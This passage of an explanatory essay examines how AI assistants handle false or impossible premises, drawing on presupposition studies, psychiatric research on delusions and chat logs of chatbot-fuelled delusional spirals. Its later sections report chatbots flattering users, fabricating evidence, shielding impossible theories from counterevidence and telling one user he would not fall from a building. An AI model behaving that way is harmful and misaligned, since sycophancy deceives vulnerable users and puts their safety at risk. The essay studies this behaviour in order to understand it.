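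Models are also less likely to challenge a false claim when the user's wording supports it more strongly. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) took about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge and tested each with five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim with citations. It compared models with and without "reasoning", in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Reasoning made the models 2–11% more accurate overall, but they still left 26–42% of false claims unchallenged, and 37–70% when the request was worded most strongly.

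Some of this improvement may come from a greater tendency to reject claims, whether true or false. Turning reasoning on raised the small Qwen 3 8B's accuracy on false claims from 54.7% to 67.2%, but lowered its accuracy on true claims from 76.8% to 69.8%. The figures for the strongest requests are also hard to interpret, because a student preparing for a debate could ask for an article in favour of a claim she rejects, and the study would count a helpful reply as an error. But Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 replies in which two of the models had supported false claims, and about 12% contained fabricated evidence, which is a fault whether or not the user believes the claim.

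Models seem especially likely to leave a false premise uncorrected when it helps them do the task. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) compares invented premises that are equally coherent and equally unsupported, but only some of which are useful for the task. Models adopted the useful ones and ignored the others. Message B carries this risk because advice on selling a drive requires assuming there is a drive to sell.

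Ordinary office work may have a similar effect. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) puts 300 false premises into routine requests, some of which tell the model not to add disclaimers, and concludes that such requests suppress corrections the model could have made. This agrees with what Wu and colleagues found when they asked models to plan around a slotted spoon. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the 300 premises. One of them, that Gemini 4.5 and GPT-6.5 exist, was false when the paper appeared in May 2026, but a premise like that can come true while the test is still in use.

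All of these studies measure how often models miss something. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, also measured how often models correct people who were right. They applied a range of methods for catching false presuppositions to four sets of questions, including CREPE and (QA)², and scored the replies from 1 to 5. In almost every setting, methods that did better on questions with false premises did worse on questions with true ones. Simply asking the model the question gave the best results on true premises and poor results on false ones.

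The weak point was fact-checking, where the models tended to reject whatever they couldn't prove. Wang and colleagues gave models individual presuppositions from questions about cancer and asked whether each was true. Gemini 3 Flash rejected at least 93% of the false ones but accepted no more than about a third of the true ones, even with web search. On simpler facts about people and things, it accepted 76% of the true ones when it could search.

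To see what this means for ordinary use, the researchers labelled 100 real questions from chatbot users and found a false premise in about 13. If F is a method's average score on questions with false premises and T its score on the rest, its expected score is

0.13F + 0.87T.

A method that loses one point on true premises needs to gain 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7 points, on false ones to break even. The scale allows a gain of at most four points, so any method that loses more than about 0.6 points on true premises does worse overall, however well it catches false ones. With this weighting, simply asking the question scored best.

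The sample of 100 is small, so the true share of false premises could easily be anywhere from 8% to 21%. A bigger limitation is that the formula treats a missed false premise as no worse than a needless correction. If missing one is w times as bad, the break-even gain falls to 6.7/w. Someone who quits their job to sell an impossible drive loses far more than seven times what a reader loses by skipping over an unnecessary sentence. So the study is good evidence against making a model check every presupposition in every question, but weak evidence against flagging a false premise when a lot is at stake.

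These collections consist of factual questions, so they can't show how often an assistant interrupts a story or a thought experiment. Models also have a related difficulty with statements about belief. A team tested 24 models on 13,000 questions, and the publisher's release, reproduced in Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, warns that models may not reliably acknowledge a user's false belief. To answer message C well, an assistant must recognise that the writer may believe in the device, without adopting that belief or denying that they hold it.

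### What depends on the premise

Bob could ignore the martini until someone's safety depended on it. Similarly, an assistant should flag a false premise when something the user may believe or do in the real world depends on the premise being true. Silence does harm when it leaves a false belief in place or supports an action that makes sense only if the belief is true. One way to apply this test is to imagine the user acting on the answer in a world where the premise is false. The parent in message A would better understand what makes a person survive, and no child would have gone anywhere, whereas the writer of message B would be left without a job or a drive.

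Suppose a novelist says her character has nearly finished a faster-than-light drive and asks whether he should approach the navy. Nothing real depends on the drive, so the assistant should answer within the story and discuss the character's pride, his debts and the admiral. If she adds that she wants the physics to be sound enough for readers who know some, she is still writing fiction but is now also asking about the real world, and the assistant should tell her what relativity rules out. People sometimes use a fictional frame to obtain harmful help. The assistant should judge that help by its real effects, since a working recipe for a poison works just as well when a character recites it.

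A physics student might ask an AI assistant how long a ship at twice the speed of light would take to reach Proxima Centauri, which is 4.2 light years away. Dividing the distance by the speed gives 2.1 years by clocks on Earth, and that number is enough for a student who knows that no ship can go that fast. If the student asks how much energy the ship would need to reach that speed, the assistant has to explain that no such amount exists, because the formula for the ship's energy, mc²/√(1 − v²/c²), would contain the square root of −3. A made-up figure would give the student a false belief about relativity.

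It isn't always clear whether someone is supposing a false premise or believing it. Physics courses are full of frictionless slopes and perfectly rigid rods, which don't exist. Students usually know this, and an assistant that pointed it out in every exercise would be annoying, but it should mention friction when a student wants to build the slope.

An inventor who asks for a two-page summary for investors is an easy case, even though he wants writing and not a judgment on the drive, because his savings and other people's money depend on the premise. The assistant should raise the drive's conflict with relativity before it writes anything, since he could delete a caveat from the end of a polished summary and use the rest as a pitch. If he replies that he knows the drive can't work, the assistant no longer has a false belief to correct, but he is still asking for help to take money using a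 false claim. The test covers what users do as well as what they believe, so this counts against writing the pitch at all.

The hardest case is a user who gives no frame. If the writer of message C believes in the device, that belief may matter a good deal, because it could affect what they think of the neighbours and say to them. The test covers anything the user *may* believe, but almost any message might come from someone who means it literally, so the test needs a threshold for how likely the belief must be.

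Let c be the harm that needlessly flagging a false premise does to a reader, h the harm of leaving a harmful belief uncorrected, and e the probability that a flag prevents that second harm. A flag is then worth adding if the chance that the writer believes the premise is greater than c/(eh). If h is 200 times c and flags always work, the threshold is one writer in 200. If flags work only one time in ten, it is one in 20. These numbers are only illustrations, but by the same formula a flag is easier to justify if it is short, because it interrupts a novelist less, and harder to justify if it seldom changes anyone's mind.

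Prefacing an answer with "if the device works" does not warn a person who is sure that it does. A plain statement is better, such as "Nobody has shown that any device can pick up thoughts through a wall." The assistant can then ask whether the message is for a story or about something that is happening to the user, which a novelist can answer quickly.

A frame can also gradually disappear during a conversation. Someone may begin with "my character's drive", shorten it to "the drive", and an hour later mention that the investors are coming on Thursday. Each message seems to follow from the last, and accommodation makes the change easy to miss because the drive has been part of the common ground all along. But the meeting may now be real, so the assistant should ask whether it is the character's or the user's before helping to prepare for it.

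## Impossible beliefs in the diagnosis and treatment of delusions

Psychiatrists have argued for more than a century about how much a belief's content reveals about the person who holds it, and they now give impossibility less weight than they once did. This debate bears on message C because no known device can pick up thoughts through a wall. Anyone who sincerely claims to own one might seem deluded for that reason alone, so asking the writer whether the device belongs to a story may seem roundabout.

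### Jaspers's three marks

In 1913 the German psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers listed three marks of a delusion: the patient is certain of it, counterarguments don't change it, and its content is false or impossible. Later textbooks turned the list into a definition. *Understanding delusions* finds almost identical versions in two textbooks from the 1980s, both of which credit Jaspers.

Jaspers himself thought the marks were only a rough guide. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts that he called it "superficial and wrong" to describe delusions simply as false beliefs that nobody can correct. He cared more about how a delusion arises and what it is like to have one, according to *Understanding incomprehensibility*. A man in a deep depression may become convinced that he is bankrupt, and other people can see how his mood led to the belief. Jaspers called this a delusion-like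 idea. He kept the term "primary delusion" for beliefs whose origin nobody else can understand, as when a patient sees a neighbour hang out a red towel and is immediately certain that the world is ending.

The third mark has exceptions in both directions. Some delusions have possible content, and a few are true. *When Delusion Becomes Reality* (2026) describes a patient who was convinced for six years that their spouse was unfaithful and saw proof in expenses and small changes of routine. Doctors diagnosed a delusion, but parts of the belief later turned out to be correct. The paper argues that the diagnosis could still be right, because the patient had read far too much into minor clues. That is a fair point about how the belief arose, but the case also shows how easily a doctor can mistake a correct suspicion for an illness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) identifies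 resistance to counterevidence as the feature that delusions share, whether or not their content is plausible.

Many people without any mental illness believe impossible things. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* uses the example of telekinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. If strange content were enough to make a belief pathological, every belief in telekinesis would be pathological. The paper concludes that bizarre content can indicate illness but can't be the illness itself. *Is acting on delusions autonomous?* likewise calls impossibility "only an accessory criterion", although it is often the feature that doctors notice most.

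Doctors probably notice when a belief is impossible because it saves them an investigation. Someone would have to make enquiries to find out whether a patient's wife is having an affair, and the answer might still be uncertain. A doctor can doubt that the neighbours' thoughts are coming through the wall without interviewing anyone. But impossibility settles only whether the belief is false, and a doctor also has to know whether the patient could give it up.

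The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which American psychiatrists use, has moved in the same direction. Its fourth edition described delusions as "erroneous beliefs". The main description in the fifth edition, DSM-5 (2013), changed this to "fixed beliefs" because clinicians often can't establish that a belief is false. However, its glossary still defines a delusion as a false belief.

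### The rise and fall of the bizarre delusion

For several decades the DSM gave bizarre delusions a special role in diagnosis. DSM-III (1980) defined a bizarre delusion as one whose content is "patently absurd" and has no possible basis in fact. DSM-III-R (1987) defined it instead as one that the person's culture would regard as totally implausible. DSM-IV (1994) required the content to be clearly implausible, not understandable and not derived from ordinary life. The definition therefore moved from something close to impossibility towards whether other people can make sense of the belief.

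A diagnosis of schizophrenia in DSM-IV normally required two characteristic symptoms, such as delusions and disorganised speech. A bizarre delusion was enough by itself if the illness had lasted long enough and disrupted the patient's life. *Bizarre delusions and DSM-III-R schizophrenia* (Goldman, Hien and colleagues, 1992) points out that the extra weight given to bizarre delusions came largely from historical tradition rather than evidence.

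The tradition goes back to Emil Kraepelin, who separated schizophrenia from paranoia, now called delusional disorder, around 1900. *Delusional disorder and its differentiation from schizophrenia* (Rossi Grauenfels, Henriksen and Nordgaard, 2026) quotes his view that the delusions of paranoia may be very implausible but stay within what is natural and possible. A patient with paranoia might fear that his food was poisoned, but Kraepelin had never known one to believe that other people were acting directly on his will by telepathy, a belief he associated with schizophrenia. Kraepelin used impossible content to tell one illness from another in patients who were ill, whereas an assistant reading message C doesn't know whether the writer is ill.

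Even for Kraepelin's purpose, the idea of a bizarre delusion is useful only if psychiatrists agree on which delusions are bizarre. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two psychiatrists each call half of all delusions bizarre, they would agree on half the cases by chance, so 50% agreement gives a kappa of 0 and complete agreement gives 1.

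Bell, Halligan and Ellis (2006) collected the published figures in *Diagnosing delusions*. The average kappa for whether a patient had a delusion was 0.69, or agreement on about 85% of cases in the example above. The average for whether a delusion was bizarre was 0.52. Some of the studies behind the second figure overestimated agreement because their raters had trained together for months or had settled cases by consensus. Without those studies, the average was 0.39, or agreement on about 70% of cases in the example.

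Two studies with overlapping material show how much the choice of raters matters. In *The reliability of three definitions of bizarre delusions* (1993), Robert Spitzer, who had led the work on DSM-III, and his colleagues reported a kappa of 0.64 for the DSM-III-R definition. The 12 raters, who judged delusions from 180 patients, were the researchers themselves or their associates. For *Interrater reliability of ratings of delusions and bizarre delusions* (1995), Ramin Mojtabai and Robert Nicholson gave 30 case descriptions adapted from that study to 50 randomly selected psychiatrists, and the kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.43. An earlier study, *The reliability of “bizarre” delusions* (1991), found similarly poor agreement, below 0.40, among 45 psychiatrists who ranged from trainees to experts.

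DSM-5 removed the special weight given to bizarre delusions, partly because of this poor agreement. A schizophrenia diagnosis now requires two symptoms, whether or not the patient's delusion is bizarre. *What is Bizarre in Bizarre Delusions?* (Cermolacce, Sass and Parnas, 2010) reports that only 4% to 8% of patients with schizophrenia had received the diagnosis because of a bizarre delusion, so the change affected few people.

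Cermolacce and his co-authors still think the concept of bizarreness is worth keeping. They argue that researchers were wrong to treat it only as a property of what a patient claims. It also lies in how the patient experiences the claim and how it comes across in a meeting with the doctor, which a list of questions about content could easily miss. Their argument may explain some of the disagreement among psychiatrists who rated written summaries, though it doesn't show that psychiatrists would agree more after meeting the patients. If they are right, an assistant that sees only a written claim has even less to go on than those raters had.

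Rossi Grauenfels and colleagues object to a different part of the revision. DSM-5 also began to allow bizarre delusions in delusional disorder without giving a reason, though earlier editions had excluded them. The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, still excludes experiences of outside influence or control from that diagnosis. The researchers reviewed case histories by six classical psychiatrists and rarely found the features they associate with schizophrenia. This supports their reading of the history, but it is weaker evidence about patients, because a psychiatrist who defines an illness by its plausible delusions is unlikely to illustrate it with a bizarre one.

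Competent psychiatrists could easily disagree about whether the belief in message B or the one in message C is bizarre. The DSM-5 chapter *Schizophrenia Spectrum and Other Psychotic Disorders* illustrates bizarre delusions with the belief that an outside force has replaced a person's internal organs without leaving a scar. Beliefs that somebody else is controlling one's mind or body usually count too. The drive in message B is physically impossible, but the wish to have made a great discovery is easy to understand, and the manual lists "having made some important discovery" among the ordinary themes of grandiose delusions. The writer of message C claims to control a device and doesn't report being controlled by one. Not everyone would find thought reading absurd, either, since 31% of Americans told Gallup in 2005 that they believed in telepathy.

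### Machines in delusions

People had delusions about impossible machines long before computers existed. In 1810 John Haslam, the apothecary of London's Bethlem Hospital, published an account of his patient James Tilly Matthews, a tea merchant. Matthews believed that a gang near the hospital was using an "Air Loom", a machine that worked with gases and magnetic rays, to put thoughts into his head and torment his body.

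The psychoanalyst Victor Tausk described a class of such beliefs in a 1919 paper on the "influencing machine". His patients spoke of a machine made of boxes, cranks, wires and batteries, usually operated by their enemies, that produced pictures, removed thoughts or caused strange sensations. They used their technical knowledge to explain how it worked, but found that no existing invention could account for its powers.

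The machines in patients' delusions change with the technology of the day. Borut Škodlar and colleagues read the records of 120 patients with schizophrenia admitted to a hospital in Ljubljana between 1881 and 2000. After radio and television spread through Slovenia, more patients had delusions of outside control that involved technical devices.

Technical impossibility is an unstable sign of illness because technology changes. *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience* (2026) gives an example of how a patient might summarize a delusion: "my neighbor is monitoring me through cameras in my home". In 1919 no camera was small enough to do this unnoticed, but today such cameras are cheap and easy to buy. A patient could have held the same belief for equally bad reasons at either time.

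### Odd beliefs in healthy people

Strange beliefs are common, so we can infer less about a writer from the content of a message than we could if such beliefs were rare. The Peters Delusions Inventory, a questionnaire for the general population, takes its themes from a psychiatric interview but softens the wording with phrases such as "do you ever feel as if". The current version has 21 items, including questions about whether people can communicate telepathically and whether electrical devices such as computers can influence the way you think.

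In the 1999 study that introduced a longer version, healthy adults said yes to a quarter of the items on average. Psychiatric inpatients with delusions scored higher, but the two groups' scores overlapped considerably. The soft wording probably raises these figures, since a person can feel for a moment as if a television programme were about them without believing it. *Occurrence and phenomenology of hallucinations in the general population* deals with this problem by counting an idea as a delusion only if the person is nearly or fully convinced of it. In a 2006 review, Daniel Freeman estimated that 1% to 3% of people outside psychiatric care have delusions as severe as those of patients, another 5% to 6% have milder ones, and a further 10% to 15% have fairly regular delusional ideas.

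For each item they endorse, people also rate how distressing the belief is, how much they think about it and how convinced they are. Emmanuelle Peters, who developed the questionnaire, explained why in a sentence quoted in *The neurobiology of schizotypy*: "It is not what you believe but how you believe it". One of her studies compared psychiatric inpatients with members of new religious movements. The religious group endorsed as many items as the inpatients and were just as convinced, but they were much less distressed and preoccupied.

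That result counts against recognising a delusion by conviction alone, and clinical scales don't rely on conviction alone. The delusions part of the Psychotic Symptom Rating Scales, a standard measure of severity, has six questions, each scored from 0 to 4. Two are about preoccupation, two about distress, one about conviction and one about how much the belief disrupts the person's life. None is about whether the belief could be true. A Chinese scale used in *Application of a cognitive-structure framework-based scenario-based education programme in schizophrenia patients* (2026) does rate absurdity, but only as one of eleven items.

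People whose beliefs have the same content can score very differently on these ratings. A woman who thinks she once picked up her sister's thoughts, and tells the story at parties, scores low on almost all of them. A man scores high if he lies awake every night listening to what he believes are his neighbours' thoughts and has stopped going to work so he won't miss any.

Distress can be a misleading sign too, because grandiose delusions can be enjoyable. The Stanford entry notes that some delusions give people a sense of meaning, and that realising a belief was delusional can bring on depression. The writer of message B may well be happier than ever. A clinician should worry about the effect on behaviour, because the writer is thinking of giving up a job.

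### Asking about imagined counterevidence

Clinicians can find out whether a belief is fixed by asking patients how they would respond to evidence against it. This tests what psychologists call belief flexibility. *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions* describes it as the ability to step back from a strongly held belief, consider that it might be mistaken, review it in light of new information and think of alternatives.

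*Targeting reasoning biases in delusions*, a small study of a training programme, explains two of the usual measures. In one, patients rate how likely they are to be mistaken on a scale from 0 to 100 (older versions asked only for a yes or no). In the other, called "reaction to hypothetical contradiction", the interviewer describes an imagined event that clearly conflicts with the delusion and asks how the patient would react. Patients count as flexible if they say they would be less sure or would drop the belief, and as inflexible if they ignore the evidence or deny that it matters.

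For message C, an interviewer might ask, "Suppose your neighbour wrote down her thoughts for an hour while you wrote down what the device picked up, and the two lists had nothing in common. What would you make of that?" Someone who answers "I suppose I'd start to wonder about the device" is flexible, while someone who answers "She'd have written a false list" is not.

The two measures can give very different results. *Metacognitive training for delusions (MCTd)* studied a Chinese sample of patients who took a course on common reasoning errors. Before the course, 57% to 59% accepted that they might be mistaken, but only 12% to 14% were flexible about the imagined contradiction. Patients seem to find it much easier to admit that they could be wrong in principle than to say that a particular piece of evidence would count against their belief. Saying "I could be wrong" is therefore weak evidence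 that a person isn't deluded, since more than half of these deluded patients said something like it.

The statement "I know this sounds crazy" may also be only weak evidence against a delusion. The DSM-5 chapter says that people with delusional disorder may have "factual insight", meaning they can report that others find their belief irrational but can't accept this themselves.

A person may also accept some corrections without giving up the main belief. Rossi Grauenfels and colleagues describe how Mario Rossi Monti compared systematic delusions to scientific theories. On this view, a delusion has a core that never changes, surrounded by a "protective belt" of lesser beliefs that the patient can adjust to answer objections. The writer of message B might thank an assistant for finding an error on page nine, correct it, and remain just as sure that the drive works. The assistant would learn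 more by asking which result would make them abandon the drive altogether.

Flexibility helps somewhat to predict who will benefit from therapy. In a London and East Anglia trial of 60 patients, published in 1997, 50% of those who received cognitive behavioural therapy improved, compared with 31% of those who received only standard care. Patients who had admitted at the start that they might be mistaken about their delusion did better in therapy. The same answer did not predict improvement in the group without therapy, which suggests that it identified people whom therapy could help rather than people who would have recovered anyway. This conclusion is tentative because the trial was small.

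Flexibility may partly reflect hope. *A pilot validation of a modified Illness Perceptions Questionnaire* found that patients did better in therapy if they thought their problems could be cured or controlled. Together, this attitude and initial paranoia explained 35% of the variation in paranoia after therapy. But patients with this attitude tended to be less rigid in their beliefs (r = −0.3), so it is hard to say whether hope or flexibility helped them.

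Flexibility can also change, so a person's answer on one day is not a permanent trait. After the Chinese course, 71% of patients were flexible about the imagined contradiction, and 62% still were at follow-up. The gain was significantly larger than in patients waiting for the course.

These findings suggest that a chatbot user who can treat an idea as a hypothesis, and say what would count against it, is less likely to hold it with fixed conviction. The evidence applies only to that idea. Some delusions concern a single topic and leave the rest of a person's thinking largely intact, so a man who believes his wife is an impostor might discuss teleporters as sensibly as anyone. The "if" in message A is therefore not evidence of what its writer thinks about their neighbours. Refusing to consider counterevidence isn't proof of delusion, since many people refuse to consider it on subjects such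 as politics or their own children.

### What therapists do

Antipsychotic drugs are the usual treatment for delusions, often together with a talking therapy. Cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis is the most studied talking therapy for them, and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends at least 16 sessions of it.

Therapists learn to respond first to the feeling, which is real whether or not the belief is true. A therapist might tell a patient who reports hearing the neighbours' thoughts and no longer sleeps that this sounds exhausting. The therapist neither endorses nor attacks the belief, but asks when it started, what the patient noticed and what else could explain it. If the patient asks, "Do you believe me?", many therapists would say that they see it differently but want to understand how the patient came to this view. When the two trust each other,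 they may agree to test the belief, with the patient predicting the result beforehand.

In some of these questions, the therapist supposes that the belief is true, for example by asking what that would mean to the patient. A patient who believes he has invented a faster-than-light drive might answer that his father would finally respect him, and the conversation can then turn to his father. The therapist uses the belief to learn about the patient but gives no advice that depends on its being true.

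The therapy helps a little on average. Meta-analyses up to 2014 found effects of about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations on various outcomes, including delusions and hallucinations, according to *Cognitive Mechanisms of Change in Delusions*. At 0.3, the average treated patient does better than about 62% of patients without the therapy. The real effect may be smaller. Sameer Jauhar and colleagues calculated in 2014 that the effect on delusions and hallucinations was 0.57 in trials where assessors knew who had received the therapy, but only 0.08 in trials where they didn't.

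It is also unclear which part of the therapy works. *Cognitive Mechanisms of Change in Delusions* found little evidence that the therapy changes the reasoning habits thought to sustain delusions. One of the better results comes from a programme that relies less on argument, which Freeman and colleagues tested in a trial reported in 2021, with 130 patients who had persistent delusions of persecution. The programme worked on sleep, worry and self-confidence, and had patients enter situations they feared so that they could learn they were safe. Patients' conviction in their delusions, rated from 0 to 100, fell about 11 points more than in a comparison group who met a therapist for friendly conversation.

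Therapists avoid contradicting patients directly because they expect it to damage trust and make patients defend the belief harder. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. In the best-known experiment, begun in 1959, the psychologist Milton Rokeach brought together three patients at a hospital in Ypsilanti, Michigan, each of whom believed he was Christ. They met regularly for two years, and none gave up the belief. One said that the other two were not really alive and that machines inside them were talking. Rokeach had no comparison group and later regretted the experiment. In 1978 Felicity Milton and colleagues compared confrontation with a gentler discussion of the evidence. The gentler method did somewhat better, but the trial was too small to be conclusive.

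Nobody seems to have tested what happens when a stranger tells someone once, politely, that their belief conflicts with known physics. The patients in most of these studies had held their delusions for years, and a plain correction might work much better on someone who has held a belief for a week. A single correction is also quite different from two years of confrontation. So the advice to therapists is a poor reason to withhold a fact, though it is a good reason not to argue with a deluded person for hours.

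### What does not carry over to a chatbot

A therapist's patients have usually had an assessment already, so the therapist can ask about sleep and distress without wondering whether the patient is writing a novel. An assistant that opened every conversation about thought-reading devices with those questions would treat many healthy people as possible patients.

The therapist's restraint also depends on having time. A therapist who says nothing in the first session about whether the neighbours' thoughts are real has 15 more sessions in which to come back to it. The patient knows that they are in therapy and can usually guess why. The writer of message C may read one reply and never return, so an assistant has more reason than a therapist to say early and plainly that no known device can do this.

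Exploring the evidence can also go wrong in a chat. A therapist asks for details to find doubts and alternatives, and stops when the session ends. A chatbot can keep discussing details all night, and each answer may help the user strengthen the protective belt around the belief. A therapist who asks how the drive gets its power might uncover a doubt, but the same question in a long conversation with a chatbot that tends to agree with its user might lead to a wiring diagram for the drive.

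A therapist who is worried about a patient can also arrange urgent care, or involve the family with the patient's agreement. An assistant can suggest that the user speak to a doctor or a friend, but it usually can't find out whether they did.

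## How models have handled delusions about impossible technology

Some people who came to believe they had invented impossible devices have shared the chats in which the belief grew. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, by a team led by Jared Moore of Stanford University, examines logs from 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the team could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, which ran ChatGPT for most users until August 2025.

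Some of the 19 people answered a survey that the team advertised between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots. The team left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the collection is good evidence of how such conversations go, but not of how common they are.

The researchers drew up 28 codes, or labels for things that a user or chatbot might do in a message, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash apply them. A message counted as delusional thinking only if it endorsed something physically impossible, logically impossible or extremely implausible, and the belief seemed genuine. Jokes, hypotheticals and fiction did not count. For example, the codebook excludes a message from a story in which a character has designed a perpetual motion machine to "get more out of a system than you put in",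 because the writer isn't claiming to have built it.

Gemini labelled 15.5% of user messages as delusional, but this figure is rough. On a sample of 20 messages, Gemini's labels matched the majority of three human judges 14 times, and the judges were unanimous on only 13. The team also revised Gemini's instructions many times to help it distinguish role-play from sincere statements. Gemini and the judges had the three preceding messages as context, so a message like C, which has no preceding messages, would probably be even harder to label.

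### Inventions, and stories that became beliefs

Nine of the 19 logs involved new pseudoscientific theories. One user believed they had invented a way to travel faster than light, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein. After the chatbot explained some physics incorrectly, another user came to believe in a method for seeing the future and decided to notify space agencies. A third thought they were in telepathic contact with the chatbot and ran experiments with it to test the idea.

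The chatbot sometimes proposed the idea first. When one user asked for mind-blowing insights about reality, it produced a new physics framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the user and chatbot then developed together.

Chatbots also defended these ideas against evidence. When a user's method failed to factor a number, the chatbot replied that the failure didn't mean the idea was wrong, because they were "still in Phase 1 of physical verification". Another user presented articles and friends' accounts suggesting that the chatbot wasn't sentient, and the chatbot dismissed them. Clinicians see this pattern in patients who adjust lesser beliefs to protect a central one, but in these conversations the chatbot came up with the adjustments.

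At least three logs began with fiction or talk about it. One user wrote a screenplay with the chatbot, grew attached to a character, asked the chatbot to play that character and fell in love with it. Another wrote stories about cosmology, had the chatbot speak as a prophet and eventually identified it as a being from the stories. A third began by discussing science fiction and came to think they were a character with supernatural powers. So when a user mentions a novel at the start of a conversation, that is good evidence that the next few messages are fiction, but weaker evidence about messages sent three months later.

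Moore's team warns against using the codes to sort deluded users from others, because many of the codes describe ordinary behaviour, such as summarising what the user said or encouraging them. The study also has no comparison group of people who talked to chatbots just as much and stayed well, so it can't show that any of this behaviour caused the delusions. It is also unclear why conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest. The romantic interest may have kept people talking, or people who were going to talk for longer anyway may have been more likely to express it.

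### Irwin, Torres and Gavalas

According to the Wall Street Journal's 2025 account, Jacob Irwin, the man with the ChronoDrive, asked ChatGPT to find flaws in his theory of faster-than-light travel. It told him the theory was sound, and he was later hospitalized with manic episodes. He has since sued OpenAI. An assistant might well recommend that the writer of message B also ask for criticism, which usually shows an open mind but does little good if the critic agrees with everything.

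Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, started using ChatGPT for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026), which draws on New York Times reporting. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. When he asked whether he could fly from the top of a 19-storey building if he fully believed he could, ChatGPT answered that if he "truly, wholly believed" it, he would not fall.

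Torres was asking about a real building and might have acted on the answer, even though his question was grammatically as hypothetical as the one about the teleporter. An assistant that relied only on the word "if" would have misread his question.

The third case is *Gavalas v. Google*, a lawsuit that a father filed in 2026 after the suicide of his son, Jonathan Gavalas. It alleges that Google's Gemini led Jonathan to believe that it was his wife and that he could join her by leaving his body behind. According to the complaint, he asked Gemini whether they were role-playing, and it told him they were not. If that is accurate, Gemini gave the wrong answer to a question that an assistant should have asked him. Google has said that Gemini told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times.

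None of these cases can show what would have happened without the chatbot. Mania often brings grand ideas, little sleep and a lot of writing, so a person who is becoming manic may seek out long conversations about a discovery. Those conversations may then make the illness worse.

### Whether agreement alone could be enough

Chandra and colleagues used a mathematical model to ask whether a chatbot that merely agrees with people could mislead someone who reasons perfectly.

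Suppose Maya thinks a certain drive is equally likely to work or not, when in fact it doesn't work. In each round she states one of the two views, choosing each with a probability equal to her confidence in it, so at first she is equally likely to state either. The bot then looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one. Each piece points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and towards the falsehood with probability 2/5. Maya updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, before the next round.

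Each report that favours a view multiplies the odds on it by

(3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5.

Maya needs odds of 99 to 1 to be 99% sure that the drive works. She reaches them once she has heard twelve more reports for the drive than against it, because 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130.

In each round, the bot is sycophantic with probability π, which means it reports whatever best supports the view Maya has just stated, even if it makes the evidence up. Otherwise it is impartial, and it picks one of its two pieces of evidence at random and reports it truthfully. Maya assumes that the bot is always impartial, so if she happens to say that the drive works and the bot agrees, she becomes more confident. She is then more likely to repeat the claim, and the bot is more likely to agree again.

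The researchers ran 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. With an impartial bot, users almost never became 99% sure of the falsehood. The share who did was significantly higher even when π was 0.1, and it reached half when π was 1, where the evidence has no influence and the user ends up believing whichever view she voiced first. A bot that made random false claims also misled users, but less often than one whose false claims matched the user's opinion. In the model, sycophancy therefore causes false certainty and adds to the harm done by made-up claims.

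Allowing the bot to say only true things helps, but a sycophantic bot can still choose which truths to mention. When Maya says that the drive works, the bot needs just one real piece of evidence on her side. It fails to find one only if both pieces point the other way, which happens with probability (3/5)² = 0.36. So it can support her with a true statement 64% of the time, whereas a randomly chosen piece of evidence would do so 40% of the time. In a real conversation, a chatbot could tell an inventor only true things about Alcubierre's solution to Einstein's equations while leaving out the negative energy that it requires.

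Another remedy is to warn people. Chandra and colleagues told the simulated user that the bot might be sycophantic, so she estimated its level of sycophancy, π, along with the answer to her question. She did better than before but remained more vulnerable than with an impartial bot. The researchers compare this to Bayesian persuasion, a result in economics. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor could choose an investigation that incriminates all the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. Half of the people it incriminates are guilty, so the judge convicts them all, and 60% of defendants go to prison even though the judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

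This has a limit, however. The judge is wrong about half of the people she convicts, but she also believes that the chance of guilt is only one half. Similarly, if Maya's expectations about chatbots are accurate, she will be wrong at most 1% of the times she becomes 99% sure of something. The ideal reasoner in the first simulation goes wrong mostly because she falsely assumes that the bot is impartial. Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, and so did Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, but both kept spiralling. Their suspicion probably helped so little because of something the model leaves out, such as lack of sleep, mania or attachment to the chatbot.

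The model also explains little about where an impossible idea comes from. Somebody who gave the drive one chance in a thousand of working would nearly always tell the bot that it can't work, and a sycophantic bot would agree. The simulation shows how a hope can turn into a conviction, but the person must already have the hope or get it from the chatbot, as in the case of the Stillness Wave.

### One delusional conversation, five models

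*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same conversation, a comparison that isn't possible with chat logs alone. A researcher first played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a chat with GPT-5 Instant on the ordinary ChatGPT service. Over 116 turns, Lee goes from speculating philosophically about whether the world is a computer simulation to believing that he is its administrator and can edit reality. The chatbot takes the name Anima, claims to be conscious and helps him keep a log of the evidence.

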